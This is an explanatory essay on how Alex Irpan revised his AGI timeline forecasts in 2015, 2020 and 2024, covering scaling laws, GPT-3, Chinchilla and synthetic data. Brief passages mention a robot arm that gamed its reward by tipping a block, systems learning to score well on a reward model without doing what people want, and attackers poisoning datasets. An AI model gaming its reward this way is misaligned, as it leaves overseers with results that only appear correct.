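# Alex Irpan's "My AI Timelines Have Sped Up" posts and the public revision of a forecast

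## Who Alex Irpan is and what he forecast in 2015

Alex Irpan is a machine learning researcher at Google. In August 2020 and January 2024, he published forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI loosely means AI that can do nearly all the work people do for money, and researchers call a forecast of its arrival a timeline. In both posts, Irpan listed his new dates beside the old ones and explained why he had changed his mind. The 2020 post also includes his 2015 forecast, which is the starting point for the later revisions.

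### Background

Irpan studied computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he did undergraduate research in Pieter Abbeel's AI laboratory. According to his blog's biography page, he doubted in his last year whether he wanted to stay in research, decided against applying for a PhD, and joined Google's AI residency to try research for one more year. He liked it and stayed, working on robot learning (getting robots to acquire skills from data), and later moved into AI safety. In May 2016, he wrote in *The Blogging Gauntlet* (Irpan, 2016) that his classes had just finished and that he would start a full-time job in a little over a month. He was therefore still an undergraduate when he made the 2015 forecast, and by his own account he had only started in machine learning around that year.

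Irpan started his blog, Sorta Insightful, in August 2015, and writes there about machine learning, puzzle hunts, card games and My Little Pony. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), by far its most popular post, is a complaint about his own specialty. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones to repeat. Deep reinforcement learning uses a many-layered neural network to choose the actions. Irpan wrote that whenever people asked him whether the method could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time.

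He gave many examples. One of the best systems of the day needed about 18 million frames of play, or 83 hours, to reach human level on a typical Atari game, which most people pick up within minutes. When he trained a program on a toy problem, balancing a simulated pendulum, three of ten runs failed, though the runs differed only in the random numbers they started with. A robot arm rewarded for the height of a block's bottom face learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it. When he looked for practical uses of deep reinforcement learning, the best he found were two projects at Google, one of which cut the power used by data centres.

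Irpan was still optimistic about the long run. He saw no reason the method couldn't work given more time, and he told readers to ask him again in a few years. Two years later Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, replied that new algorithms had dealt with most of the problems on Irpan's list. The 2018 post is some evidence that Irpan doesn't habitually overrate new results, which makes his later shift to earlier dates more interesting than it would be from an enthusiast. But the post is about one technique and contains little about AGI. Its remark on hardware is relevant to the forecasts, though. Irpan knew people who believed that scaling up hardware was the most influential thing anyone could do for AI, and he was sceptical that hardware would fix everything.

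### The 2015 dates

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) reports that in 2015 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

Each percentage is cumulative, so the 50% for 2050 includes the 10% for 2045. The 50% date is the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The last 10% covers everything after 2070, including the possibility that AGI never comes. Subtracting each line from the next shows how much probability falls in each period, and dividing that by the number of years in the period gives the yearly average.

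| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2045 | 10% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 2046 to 2050 | 40% | 8 percentage points |
| 2051 to 2070 | 40% | 2 percentage points |
| After 2070, or never | 10% | – |

The forecast looks strange because the yearly chance of AGI is low for thirty years, 24 times as high for the next five, and then lower again. A person who held to it and saw no AGI by the end of 2045 would have to give AGI a 44% chance (40 out of the remaining 90) of arriving in the next five years. Irpan abandoned this pattern in 2020, when he moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045.

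One event can't show whether percentages like these were good. Irpan gave AGI at most a 10% chance of arriving by 2044, but its arrival by then wouldn't prove him wrong, because events with a 10% chance do happen. Checking calibration, the match between stated percentages and how often the predicted things come true, takes many forecasts. In an anniversary post published the same day as the 2020 timeline, Irpan (2020) went back to four planned blog posts. He had given himself chances of 20%, 25%, 50% and 35% of finishing them by the end of 2019. He had written none of them, and he called his calibration awful. That seems too harsh. If the four were independent, his percentages implied about a 20% chance of writing none, so the miss is weak evidence either way.

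No text of the 2015 AGI forecast is known. Irpan wrote in 2020 that he had made it in 2015, but he didn't link to it or say where he had made it. He could have posted it on Facebook, where he has since recalled writing long posts before he started the blog. The 2020 post is the only source for the forecast's dates and for most of the beliefs behind them, so hindsight may have affected his account. Because he was announcing that his timeline had sped up, he also had a mild reason to remember the old one as slow. However, the 2015 dates are bunched between 2045 and 2050, an obvious flaw that Irpan himself criticises in the post. If he had reconstructed the forecast to suit his argument, he would probably have made it more sensible.

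Irpan's dates were ordinary for their time, except for the 10% date. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists for their own 10%, 50% and 90% years for "high-level machine intelligence", roughly a machine that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. A review of AI forecasts by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), updated in 2016, gives the median answers as 2024, 2050 and 2070. Irpan's 50% and 90% dates are the same. He doesn't mention the survey, and round numbers can easily match by chance, so it's unclear whether he knew of it. The scientists disagreed widely, and their average 90% year was 2168, nearly a century after the median. The same review includes a chart by the researcher Katja Grace that combines the published predictions and surveys known at the time, which cluster around 2040 to 2050.

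Irpan's median of 2050 was similar to other forecasts, but his 10% date was 21 years later than the scientists' median 10% date. He stood out in 2015 for his confidence that AGI would not arrive soon.

### What he believed in 2015

Much of that confidence had to do with deep learning's reliance on labels. The boom of the mid-2010s ran mostly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have marked with the right answer, such as photographs tagged with the objects in them. In unsupervised learning, the model looks for structure in unlabeled data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. Irpan regarded this as obviously the right way to learn, since people learn most things without labels, but also as a waste of time for anyone who needed something to work soon. He knew of exceptions such as word2vec and GloVe, programs that had learned interesting relationships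 between words from plain text, but he recalled that unsupervised learning had produced "nothing great" for images.

Transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another, had succeeded in computer vision. Researchers would train a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and reuse the visual features it had learned for other purposes. Irpan thought these features, which also came from labels, were the closest thing the field had to general behaviour.

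From this he concluded that human labelling would become a bottleneck. Models were growing, and so were the labelled datasets used to train them. A model ten times larger is easy to define, and although it is harder to train, training it doesn't take ten times as many people. Collecting ten times as many labels does, because a person has to make each judgement. If models kept growing by orders of magnitude, they would eventually need an absurd amount of human supervision. Reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem, because people still have to either check that the system isn't collecting its reward by some trick, as with the tipped block, or supply the reward through ratings, which are also labels. The argument is sound as long as progress depends on labels, and by 2020 Irpan had begun to doubt that it did.

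Irpan also guessed in 2015 that half of the progress towards AGI would come from better algorithms and half from more compute, meaning the computation that goes into training or running a model. He called this a "horrid simplification", and it is one, because the halves aren't independent. Faster hardware lets researchers try more ideas, and better ideas make better use of the hardware. The 50% isn't based on a calculation and is best read as a statement of his attitude. He thought that the models of 2015 lacked several things that a general intelligence would need, and he wasn't convinced that more compute would supply them. His scepticism about hardware in the 2018 post is consistent with this, and it helps to check his recollection because he published that post two years before he described his 2015 views.

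In 2015, Irpan couldn't have said what those missing things were. If asked how anyone would build AGI, he would have said he had "no earthly idea", and he saw no real progress on any of the problems he associated with human-level intelligence.

These beliefs fit a late date better than a precise one. A forecaster who can't say how something will be built, and who expects half the work to come from ideas nobody has had yet, has little reason to put 40% of his probability into a single five-year window three decades away. Irpan doesn't explain how he chose the dates in his 2015 forecast. He admits that he picked the particular years in the 2020 forecast by gut feeling, and he seems to have picked the earlier ones the same way.

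### What counts as AGI

In his 2020 post, Irpan defined AGI as an AI system that "matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95%+) economically valuable ...". He preferred this to other definitions because it focuses on what would change society most and leaves open how the system gets there. He adopted it only "for this post" and doesn't say whether he had the same definition in mind in 2015. Some of the difference between the 2015 and 2020 forecasts could therefore come from a change in definition, though nothing in his account suggests it.

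A reader of the 2020 post objected that the definition had, in a sense, already been met. Two hundred years ago most work was farming, and machines now do more than 95% of what those farmers did. Nobody considers those machines AGI. People moved to other jobs, and those became the economically valuable work. The definition therefore needs to specify which year's jobs the 95% refers to.

It also needs a measure, and the same reader considered several. Unemployment of 95% would not work, because people may keep working at whatever they do comparatively well, even if machines are better at everything. Counting how many of today's jobs computers have taken over is difficult, because some jobs will have changed so much that neither a person nor a computer clearly does them any more. The share of spending that goes to computers is also a poor measure, since they could do most of the work and still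 account for little of the money if computing is cheap. The reader suggested waiting until total spending on compute reached 20 times all wages, which is clear enough, but conceded that this might never happen, even with AI far beyond human ability.

Part of this objection doesn't apply, because Irpan's wording concerns what a system can match people at. Unemployment and spending are irrelevant to that, since they depend on how far firms have adopted the system. A combine harvester doesn't match a farmer at farming in general, and it isn't an AI system. But the definition still needs a baseline. A system could pass the test once and for all if the baseline were a fixed list of the jobs of 2020, whereas a list of current jobs would change as machines improve, because paid work shifts towards whatever they still do badly. OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming humans at "most economically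 valuable work", has the same weakness, and ParrotRobot (2025) called it tricky to define in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

In the January 2024 post, Irpan clarified that AGI could mean AIs doing either all of the work of 95% of people or 95% of the work of all people. These would be very different societies. In a workforce of 100 people on a forty-hour week, the first case would leave five workers with their whole jobs and the rest with nothing to do that a machine couldn't. In the second, all 100 would keep two hours of work a week.

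The clarification leaves the baseline year and the unit open, and the unit could be hours, wages or tasks. The original definition is about AIs matching people at work, but the clarification is about AIs doing the work, which blurs a distinction the original wording had kept fairly clear. If a system could do all of the world's bookkeeping but few firms had bought it, bookkeeping would count towards the 95% under the definition but hardly at all under the clarification.

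Irpan is more definite about manual work, stating in an appendix to the 2024 post that the 95% includes physical actions in the real world. A program that could do every office job and nothing else would not meet his definition of AGI. His dates therefore depend on progress in robotics, the field he was working in when he made both published forecasts.

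## The 2020 revision and its reasons

In August 2020, Irpan moved his 10% date for AGI from 2045 to 2035 and his 50% date from 2050 to 2045. He kept the 90% date at 2070. He said he had no argument for these particular years, or for a shift of ten years instead of five or fifteen, because both came from "a gut feeling". He thought his reasons for moving the dates earlier mattered more, and invited readers to choose their own adjustment after seeing them.

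| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast | Years away in 2015 | Years away in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 30 | 15 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 35 | 25 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 55 | 50 |

The new forecast spreads the probability of AGI more evenly over time than the old one. It adds an average of about 0.7 percentage points a year up to 2035, 4 points a year over the following ten years, and 1.6 points a year from then until 2070. The yearly increase still jumps once the total probability reaches 10%, but it grows sixfold instead of 24-fold as in the old forecast.

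### More uncertainty

Irpan expected machine learning to surprise him occasionally, and said he would count it as a personal failing if it never did. But over the previous five years, it had surprised him more often than he thought normal. Unsupervised learning had improved much faster than he expected, deep reinforcement learning a little faster, and transfer learning more slowly. He concluded that he had been overconfident, and widened the gap between his 10% and 90% dates from 25 years to 35.

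Surprises in both directions are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions, but Irpan widened his only towards the present, so uncertainty alone can't account for the change. His other complaint about the 2015 forecast explains more of it. The old dates, which he now called "absurdly skewed", put 5 years between the 10% and 50% marks and 20 years between the 50% and 90% marks. Some skew is reasonable, since AGI might take a very long time or never arrive, but the old forecast left almost no room for AGI to arrive well before the 50% date. The new gaps are 10 and 25 years.

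### Better research tools

Some years before the post, an acquaintance told Irpan that there was no fire alarm for AGI, a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, started from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributed this to fear of looking foolish. He said a fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argued that nothing will do this for AGI before it arrives, because people will be able to dispute every earlier sign.

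Irpan didn't read the essay at the time, because he thought he knew the argument. He had heard that Enrico Fermi doubted a nuclear chain reaction was possible just a few years before he worked on the Manhattan Project, and that two years before AlphaGo achieved superhuman Go, the Go programmer Rémi Coulom had predicted it was about ten years away. When Irpan finally read the essay, out of boredom, he found that his friends had never passed on its useful ideas.

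Irpan changed his forecast because of Yudkowsky's argument against researchers who find their work hard and infer that AGI must be distant. Yudkowsky objected that the people who eventually build AGI will have better tools. He had asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything the whole field could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. Researchers at the frontier won't notice their work getting easier, because employers don't pay them to do what has become easy. Their work will therefore feel about equally hard whether AGI is fifty years away or two.

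Irpan decided that he had made this mistake, and that correcting it "deserved shaving off a few years". The tools he had in mind included software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, which had replaced clumsier ones, but also research on other subjects. Irpan cared about controlling robots, and a robot that works from camera images needs computer vision, so advances by vision researchers had driven many of the promising results in his field.

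He also argued that improvements to tools multiply, so a tenfold gain can come from one breakthrough or from ten separate improvements of about 1.26 times each. The ten smaller improvements may be much easier to get, especially if ten people with different skills each work on one.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when the improvements act on the same quantity. If a chip runs 1.26 times faster and better code uses 1.26 times as much of its capacity, the gains multiply. But if a project has ten stages of equal length and each becomes 1.26 times faster, the whole project becomes 1.26 times faster, not ten times faster. Research involves both situations, and Irpan's claim that "most" improvements multiply is a judgement from experience.

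Yudkowsky thought that hardly anyone could time such developments more than a year or two ahead, and he was arguing against confident forecasts that AGI was distant. His argument supports a wider forecast at least as much as an earlier one. It gave Irpan a reason to make his dates earlier only because he believed he had been extrapolating from the tools of 2015.

### Learning without labels

In 2015, Irpan expected progress to run into a shortage of human labels. By 2020, several papers had weakened that expectation. In one that he singled out, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), Grill, Strub and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled pictures. The network receives a cropped and recoloured version of a picture and learns to predict how a second network will represent a different version of it. The second network is a slow-moving average of the first, so the two improve together.

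The method grew out of an odd observation. Features from a network with random settings gave only 1.4% accuracy in naming the objects in ImageNet pictures, but features from a network trained only to predict the random network's outputs gave 18.8%. Grill and colleagues repeated this process with progressively better targets and reached 74.3%, or 79.6% with a larger network. They used labels only at the end, to fit a simple classifier to the finished features. For comparison, *Barlow Twins* (2021) lists 76.5% for a network of the smaller type trained with labels throughout. The pictures still came from ImageNet, a carefully assembled collection, so the method was not yet learning from whatever images happened to be available.

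Irpan then asked whether larger models needed proportionally more labels. He looked at scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. Size here means the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models on larger and larger portions of a dataset and found the model size that worked best on each. For images, the best size grew as the amount of data raised to the power 0.573, so a model ten times larger goes with 10^(1/0.573), or about 56, times as many images. Irpan called this "awful news". For text he gave an exponent of 0.72, which means about 24 times the data for a model ten times larger.

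Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found the opposite for text, with data growing more slowly than the model, in proportion to model size to the power 0.74. A model ten times larger needs 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times the data. Irpan wrote 4 without showing how he got it, and summarized the two papers as a range from 4 to 50 times. The lower end of that range is for text and the upper end is for images. The figures for text alone are 5.5 and 24.

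Irpan attributed the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' assumption of a fixed compute budget. They found that the best use of a fixed budget is to train a very large model briefly, whereas Hestness and colleagues, as far as Irpan could tell, had always trained until their models stopped improving. But Kaplan and colleagues derived the 0.74 exponent without a fixed budget, from runs that they continued until the error on unseen text stopped falling. They were studying overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training data and does worse on new text, and the exponent gives the rate at which data must grow to keep that penalty negligible. They add that increasing data at this rate is typically not the most efficient use of compute.

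Their separate result for a fixed budget is that as compute C grows, model size should grow as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. Data should then grow as model size to the power 0.37 (0.27/0.73), so a model ten times larger should get only 2.3 times as much data. Irpan's explanation should therefore have led him to a lower figure than the one he used. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) make the same slip in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of more than fifty papers on scaling, where they present the 0.74 exponent as advice on dividing a compute budget.

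The more likely explanation is that the two teams asked different questions. Hestness and colleagues fixed the amount of data and looked for the best model size, after removing techniques that might limit what a model could fit. Kaplan and colleagues asked how much data a given model needs before overfitting stops mattering, and they kept one of those techniques, dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. They also studied mainly Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, whereas the earlier team used older designs. In the text experiments of Hestness and colleagues, the exponent varied from 0.69 to 0.92 with the network and training procedure, so a tenfold larger model would need between 12 and 28 times as much data.

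Later work changed the fixed-budget figure. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of more than 400 models, concluded that data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger needs ten times more data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) summarises the errors that later researchers found in the older estimate: it used small models, left out some parameters, and gave every run the same warm-up period, whatever its size.

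| Question | Source | Data for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Which model size best fits a set of images? | Hestness and colleagues | 56 times |
| Which model size best fits a body of text? | Hestness and colleagues, with Irpan's exponent | 24 times |
| How much text prevents overfitting? | Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5 times |
| How should a fixed compute budget be split? | Kaplan and colleagues | 2.3 times |
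| How should a fixed compute budget be split? | *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | 10 times |

Irpan's argument holds despite his mistake, because it didn't depend on the low figure. He wrote that even four times as many labels is "still a lot". A model a thousand times larger would need 64 times as many labels at his figure of 4, about 170 times as many at the correct 5.5, and more than 170,000 times as many at the rate for images.

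His solution was to use labels already contained in the data, as in next-word prediction, where the text itself provides the answer. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 largely on web text, with some automatic filtering but nobody checking every sentence. Irpan granted that a thousand labelled examples are more useful than a thousand unlabelled ones, but the same effort yields far more unlabelled data, and he thought that even junk might become marginally useful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) later supported this idea, reporting that larger models, given enough training, did better when trained on unfiltered web text than on filtered text. Asked whether unsupervised learning was already good enough in 2020, Irpan answered "100% not", though it was closer than he had expected.

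### GPT-3

Irpan had changed his dates before people started experimenting with GPT-3, but their results prompted him to write the post. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) had introduced the model in May. It had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Users described a task in words, sometimes with a few examples, and the model attempted it without further training. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100. GPT-3 scored 81.5 from an instruction alone and 85 with examples. It did poorly on some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

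Standard tests missed much of what excited people about GPT-3. The essayist Gwern observed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the usual scores would not lead anyone to expect the jokes and working code it produced. Irpan was most interested in the code. In one demonstration from July 2020, a user described a web page layout in plain English and GPT-3 wrote the program for it. Irpan wrote that if such tools became five times better, he wouldn't be surprised if they became critical aids for routine programming, though he expected people to keep doing systems design, code verification and debugging for now.

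This mattered for his timeline because much of AI research is programming. Researchers already used automatic searches to choose the settings of their experiments, but a search can only try options that somebody has thought of and coded. Irpan had made a similar criticism of OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained it in simulations with randomly varied conditions, and he thought the real work was the year people spent finding out which conditions to vary. A model that could quickly write the code for each new idea would make such methods more promising.

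Irpan also noted that GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at once, often needed careful prompting, and had no intentions. He guessed that adding intent or agency would be much harder than it sounded. As for prompting, he remembered learning as a child to phrase queries to suit the search engines of the time. People had put up with that because the results were worth it, and he thought they might do the same with GPT-3.

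### A larger share for compute

Irpan raised his estimate of compute's share of the progress towards AGI from 50%, his 2015 guess, to 65%. Scaling up had produced many successes since then, and he suspected that many human-like ways of learning might emerge in larger models. He also suspected that people overrate their own intelligence, which would make it easier for a machine to match.

He thought a larger share for compute meant AGI would arrive sooner, because compute grows faster than ideas do. The supply of ideas depends on the size of the research community, while consumers worldwide pay for better hardware. He didn't derive his dates from the percentages, though. He didn't say how much compute AGI would need, and he disliked forecasts that estimate the human brain's computing power and extend a hardware trend until it reaches that level.

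Performance had kept improving as models grew by two orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and Irpan thought it wouldn't be strange if that continued for another two. The known obstacle was an inconsistency that Kaplan and colleagues had found in their own formulas. If data grew as slowly as they advised for a fixed compute budget, a large enough model would have to perform better than its data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters, about six times the size of GPT-3, though the figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. Irpan expected models to keep improving past that point, but at a different rate. The obstacle looks weaker now because it depended on data growing slowly, and the 2022 finding was that data should grow as fast as the model.

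More kinds of data would also help. OpenAI had used large Transformers to generate music and images, though specialised systems did better at both. Irpan thought critics who focused on this missed the point that one design worked tolerably well on very different data. A single model might learn from text, pictures and sound together, and then it would not run short of data.

Irpan (2024) attributed most of his 2020 change to evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger versions of current models are enough for AGI. In 2020, however, he had said his biggest shift was that when he thought about building AGI, he now had "some idea how it could happen, assuming you get lucky".

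### Assuming that AGI is close

Irpan spelled out that idea in an exercise he called "Trying Hard To Say No". He assumed that AGI was possible soon, worked out what would have to be true, and then asked whether he believed it. It is easy to list many arguments that AGI can't happen, but someone who wants to be right that it is far away needs to answer the best case that it is near.

Irpan reasoned that if AGI came soon, the field wouldn't have time to change its approach completely. Progress would have to come from scaling up existing models, which takes a lot of money. So he imagined a company using a model of GPT-3's size or larger to build a product that made people much more productive, as spreadsheets once had. Revenue from businesses would attract investment and pay for hardware to run larger models, and researchers could use whatever capacity the customers left idle.

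The product would also speed up research directly. Irpan guessed that coding twice as fast would give about 1.5 times the research output. The figure is exact for someone who spends two-thirds of their working time on code, since halving the coding time cuts the total by a third.

Part of this had already happened. Google considered making its own chips for neural networks as early as 2006, but the need became urgent in 2013, when the company realised that demand for neural networks could force it to double its number of data centres. By 2020 it was on its third generation of these chips.

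Next, Irpan supposed that learning from several kinds of data was easier than expected. Large models would pick up object tracking and basic physics from images alone, and soon nobody would train anything from scratch. Researchers in different fields would converge on the few methods that improve with more compute, and so could learn more from one another. The resulting model would handle language, speech and vision, and would lack only senses such as touch and taste. Irpan doubted that intelligence depends on those senses, and remarked that text is arguably enough to pretend to be human.

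This last step falls short of Irpan's own definition of AGI, which also covers physical work. He doesn't explain how the model would come to control a robot, which is surprising given that he worked on robot learning.

Irpan thought the scenario was worth taking seriously but unlikely, because so much had to go right at once. Models had to learn from mixed data, new abilities had to keep emerging with scale, hardware had to become efficient enough, and there had to be enough clean energy to run it. He didn't assign probabilities to these conditions, but four conditions with independent 60% chances would all hold only 13% of the time. These conditions aren't independent, though, since a profitable product would help pay for the hardware and energy. AGI could also arrive soon by some route he hadn't thought of, so doubts about this scenario are only a limited reason to doubt that AGI will arrive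 soon.

His main worry was that unsupervised learning might be far harder outside language. Its early successes had been with words, perhaps because sentences are built from reusable parts and pictures aren't. If so, he admitted, he could be paying too much attention to the successes. He was also cautious because transfer learning had progressed slowly, and he didn't think GPT-3 by itself justified radically changing his view. For these reasons, he wrote, he was adjusting his estimates by only "a few years", although his 10% date had moved by ten.

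## The 2024 revision and how its reasoning has held up

In January 2024, Irpan moved his 10% date for AGI from 2035 to 2028. He kept his 50% date at 2045 and his 90% date at 2070, and added a 25% date of 2035.

Irpan brought the early date closer and left the late ones alone because he considered two hypotheses. In the first, the scaling hypothesis, scaling keeps working, engineers solve the problems of building larger models fairly soon, and AGI comes quickly. In the second, scaling runs out before AGI, and researchers need a long time to find ideas far from current methods. He thought the evidence so far favoured the first.

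This explains the new 10% date better than it explains the unchanged median. More confidence in scaling should also raise the chance of AGI by 2045, since anyone who believes in scaling expects AGI well before then. Suppose AGI were certain by 2045 if scaling works and impossible by then if it doesn't. A median of 2045 would then imply a 50% chance that scaling works, but Irpan called it the more likely hypothesis. Perhaps he had come to expect scaling, if it worked, to work faster than he had thought in 2020. Or he may have left the later dates alone because they didn't feel wrong to him.

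### How much of the change is new

Part of any revision comes from the passage of time, because a forecaster who sees three years go by without AGI has to drop the probability assigned to those years and scale up the rest. If the first 10% of the 2020 forecast is spread evenly from August 2020 to the end of 2035, about 2.2 percentage points fall before January 2024. That leaves 97.8 points, of which 7.8 fall by the end of 2035. Updated only for the passage of time, the 2020 forecast therefore gives AGI about an 8% chance (7.8/97.8) by 2035. The other rows are calculated the same way.

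| AGI by the end of | 2020 forecast | 2020 forecast, given no AGI by January 2024 | 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% (interpolated) | 3% | 10% |
| 2035 | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| 2045 | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| 2070 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Irpan roughly tripled his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 and by 2035, and left the later chances where the passage of time alone would have put them. The new forecast is also much smoother than those of 2015 and 2020, which had sudden jumps. The probability rises by about 2 percentage points a year until 2035, 2.5 a year until 2045 and 1.6 a year until 2070. His two hypotheses would instead suggest one cluster of probability in the near future and another much later.

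### How he graded the 2020 post

Irpan gave himself full credit for his main claim from 2020, that important abilities emerge as models grow. By 2024, many more people believed it.

His clearest miss concerned GPT-3's lack of intent. He had guessed that changing the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces, to add intent or agency would be much harder than it sounded. Developers could instead keep the same loss, based on predicting the next word, and train the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. Irpan pointed to a chart from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. By his reading, a model of 1.5 billion parameters tuned on such examples did better than an untuned model of 175 billion. He thought this result had made ChatGPT possible with the compute of the time. The tuned model might only appear to follow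 a user's intent, but he considered that close enough to the real thing.

The guess about agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, fared better. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 people still found AI agents too unreliable to use. Programmers began giving them whole projects that December, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Wiblin knows of no better explanation for the improvement than more scaling and reinforcement learning. Agency was hard to add, but it took about five years and did not require a new approach.

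Irpan was also struck by how his 2020 scenario, in which a popular AI product pays for ever larger models, had turned out. He had judged it unlikely, and now wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true". That was a little generous in January 2024, because the scenario began with a tool that greatly raised productivity and earned a net profit. Irpan granted that ChatGPT had not hugely boosted productivity, and he had heard that Microsoft was losing $20 per user on its assistant Copilot. He guessed that most AI services could make money but ran at a loss to grow. Investors were paying for the hardware in the hope of later profits.

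The scenario fits 2026 much better. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May 2026, and its gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in a year. Gross margin excludes research and training, so the company could still lose money overall, but customers were now covering part of those costs. Demand for hardware also grew faster than supply. By July 2026, renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost 50% more than it had in December, even though the world's supply of AI compute was tripling every year.

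Irpan had less to correct on other subjects. Research tools had improved about as he expected, though he had not foreseen how many outsiders would start doing research through the interfaces AI companies sell. In 2020 he had complained that transfer learning was slow, but by 2024 hardly anyone worked on special techniques for it, because large models trained on internet text could attempt new tasks without them. He credited progress in unsupervised learning to compute and saw no algorithmic advance big enough to affect his timeline.

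For these reasons, he raised his estimate of compute's share of progress towards AGI from 65% to 80%. He still valued ideas such as chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, but he noted that researchers were already using models to search for better prompts.

### Why Chinchilla didn't move him

The best-known correction to the scaling laws since 2020 had little effect on Irpan's dates. The 2022 paper that introduced the Chinchilla model concluded that data should grow as fast as model size, which meant developers had been making their models too large for their data. Irpan guessed that this correction made models only slightly more capable for the same compute and data. He admitted he hadn't seen hard numbers, because the large laboratories now treated their scaling laws as trade secrets.

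He thought the main benefit was to products, because smaller models answer faster. Google's research on search engines in the early 2010s had found that people use a slow service less even when its results are worth the wait. He also pointed out that the Chinchilla rule almost entirely ignores the compute needed to run a model after training. By the usual approximation, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and generating text takes about two. A model that generates three times as many tokens as it was trained on has therefore used as much compute generating text as it did in training. A company that expects heavy use does better to train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends.

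This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it leaves out the effect on data. With 100 times more compute, the fixed-budget rule of 2020 called for about 3.5 times as much data, while the Chinchilla rule calls for 10 times as much. Irpan considered data a harder problem than hardware, so this nearly threefold difference matters for his forecast.

### Training on what models produce

In 2024, Irpan again assumed that AGI was close and worked out how it would come about. Products, funding and hardware no longer needed explaining in this scenario, so he asked what could still make scaling fail and settled on a lack of data. Developers were already trying to train on everything on the internet, and they competed by buying or commissioning better material. Adobe, for example, had advertised for 500 to 1,000 photos of bananas in real-life situations. But under the scaling laws, each further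 step in performance takes many times more data than the last, and he doubted that people could collect enough by hand.

His solution was synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produces. The precedent was self-play, in which a program plays a game against copies of itself. A score shows which moves led to wins, and training makes those moves more likely. The stronger program then plays new games and produces better data, so more compute can yield more data without human labels. Irpan remembered that self-play had succeeded only in narrow conditions. It needed something like a game with at most a few hundred different entities, a true measure of success that was neither too easy nor too hard to achieve, and a simulation that ran faster than real time and was easy to restart.

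Irpan thought something similar might now work for language models. Dialogue would replace the game, generated text would replace the moves, and a reward model trained to judge answers would replace the score. He cited a finding that GPT-4 labelled data about as accurately as paid human workers, and Anthropic's method of training models on feedback from other models. He expected that people would eventually give direct feedback only to get a model started on a new use or to check samples of its data. He was unsure how long this would take, and conceded that the gains might shrink or never arrive.

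His own list of conditions shows a gap in the analogy. A game has a true score, but a reward model only estimates what people want, and a system can learn to score well on the estimate without doing what people want. The idea should therefore work best where a computer can check an answer, for instance by running a program's tests, and less well where only a person can judge it.

### The objections he answered

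In an appendix to the post, Irpan replied to objections, which he called "bears". One is that AI-written text is spreading across the internet and will make it worse as training data, and that attackers could deliberately poison datasets. Irpan expected this to matter for a while and then fade, since his argument already assumed that suitably filtered AI text would become good enough to train on. This reply mostly restates the assumption rather than defending it. He worried more about tests, because answers that leak into the training data make a model look better than it is. He thought the field could still make progress, as robot learning research had continued even though its tests had been expensive and bad since 2016.

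Another objection is that recent progress was a one-off. Sometimes the ideas for a much better system already exist but nobody has combined them, a situation called an overhang. Once people believe in the ideas, they catch up quickly, and extrapolating from that period overestimates later progress. Irpan agreed that there were fewer overhangs in 2024 than in 2020, but replied that nobody can tell when the next one will appear, and that a forecast made during a lull goes wrong in the same way as one made during a burst. If he was right about the overhangs, though, he should have given some of the progress since 2020 less weight as evidence for scaling.

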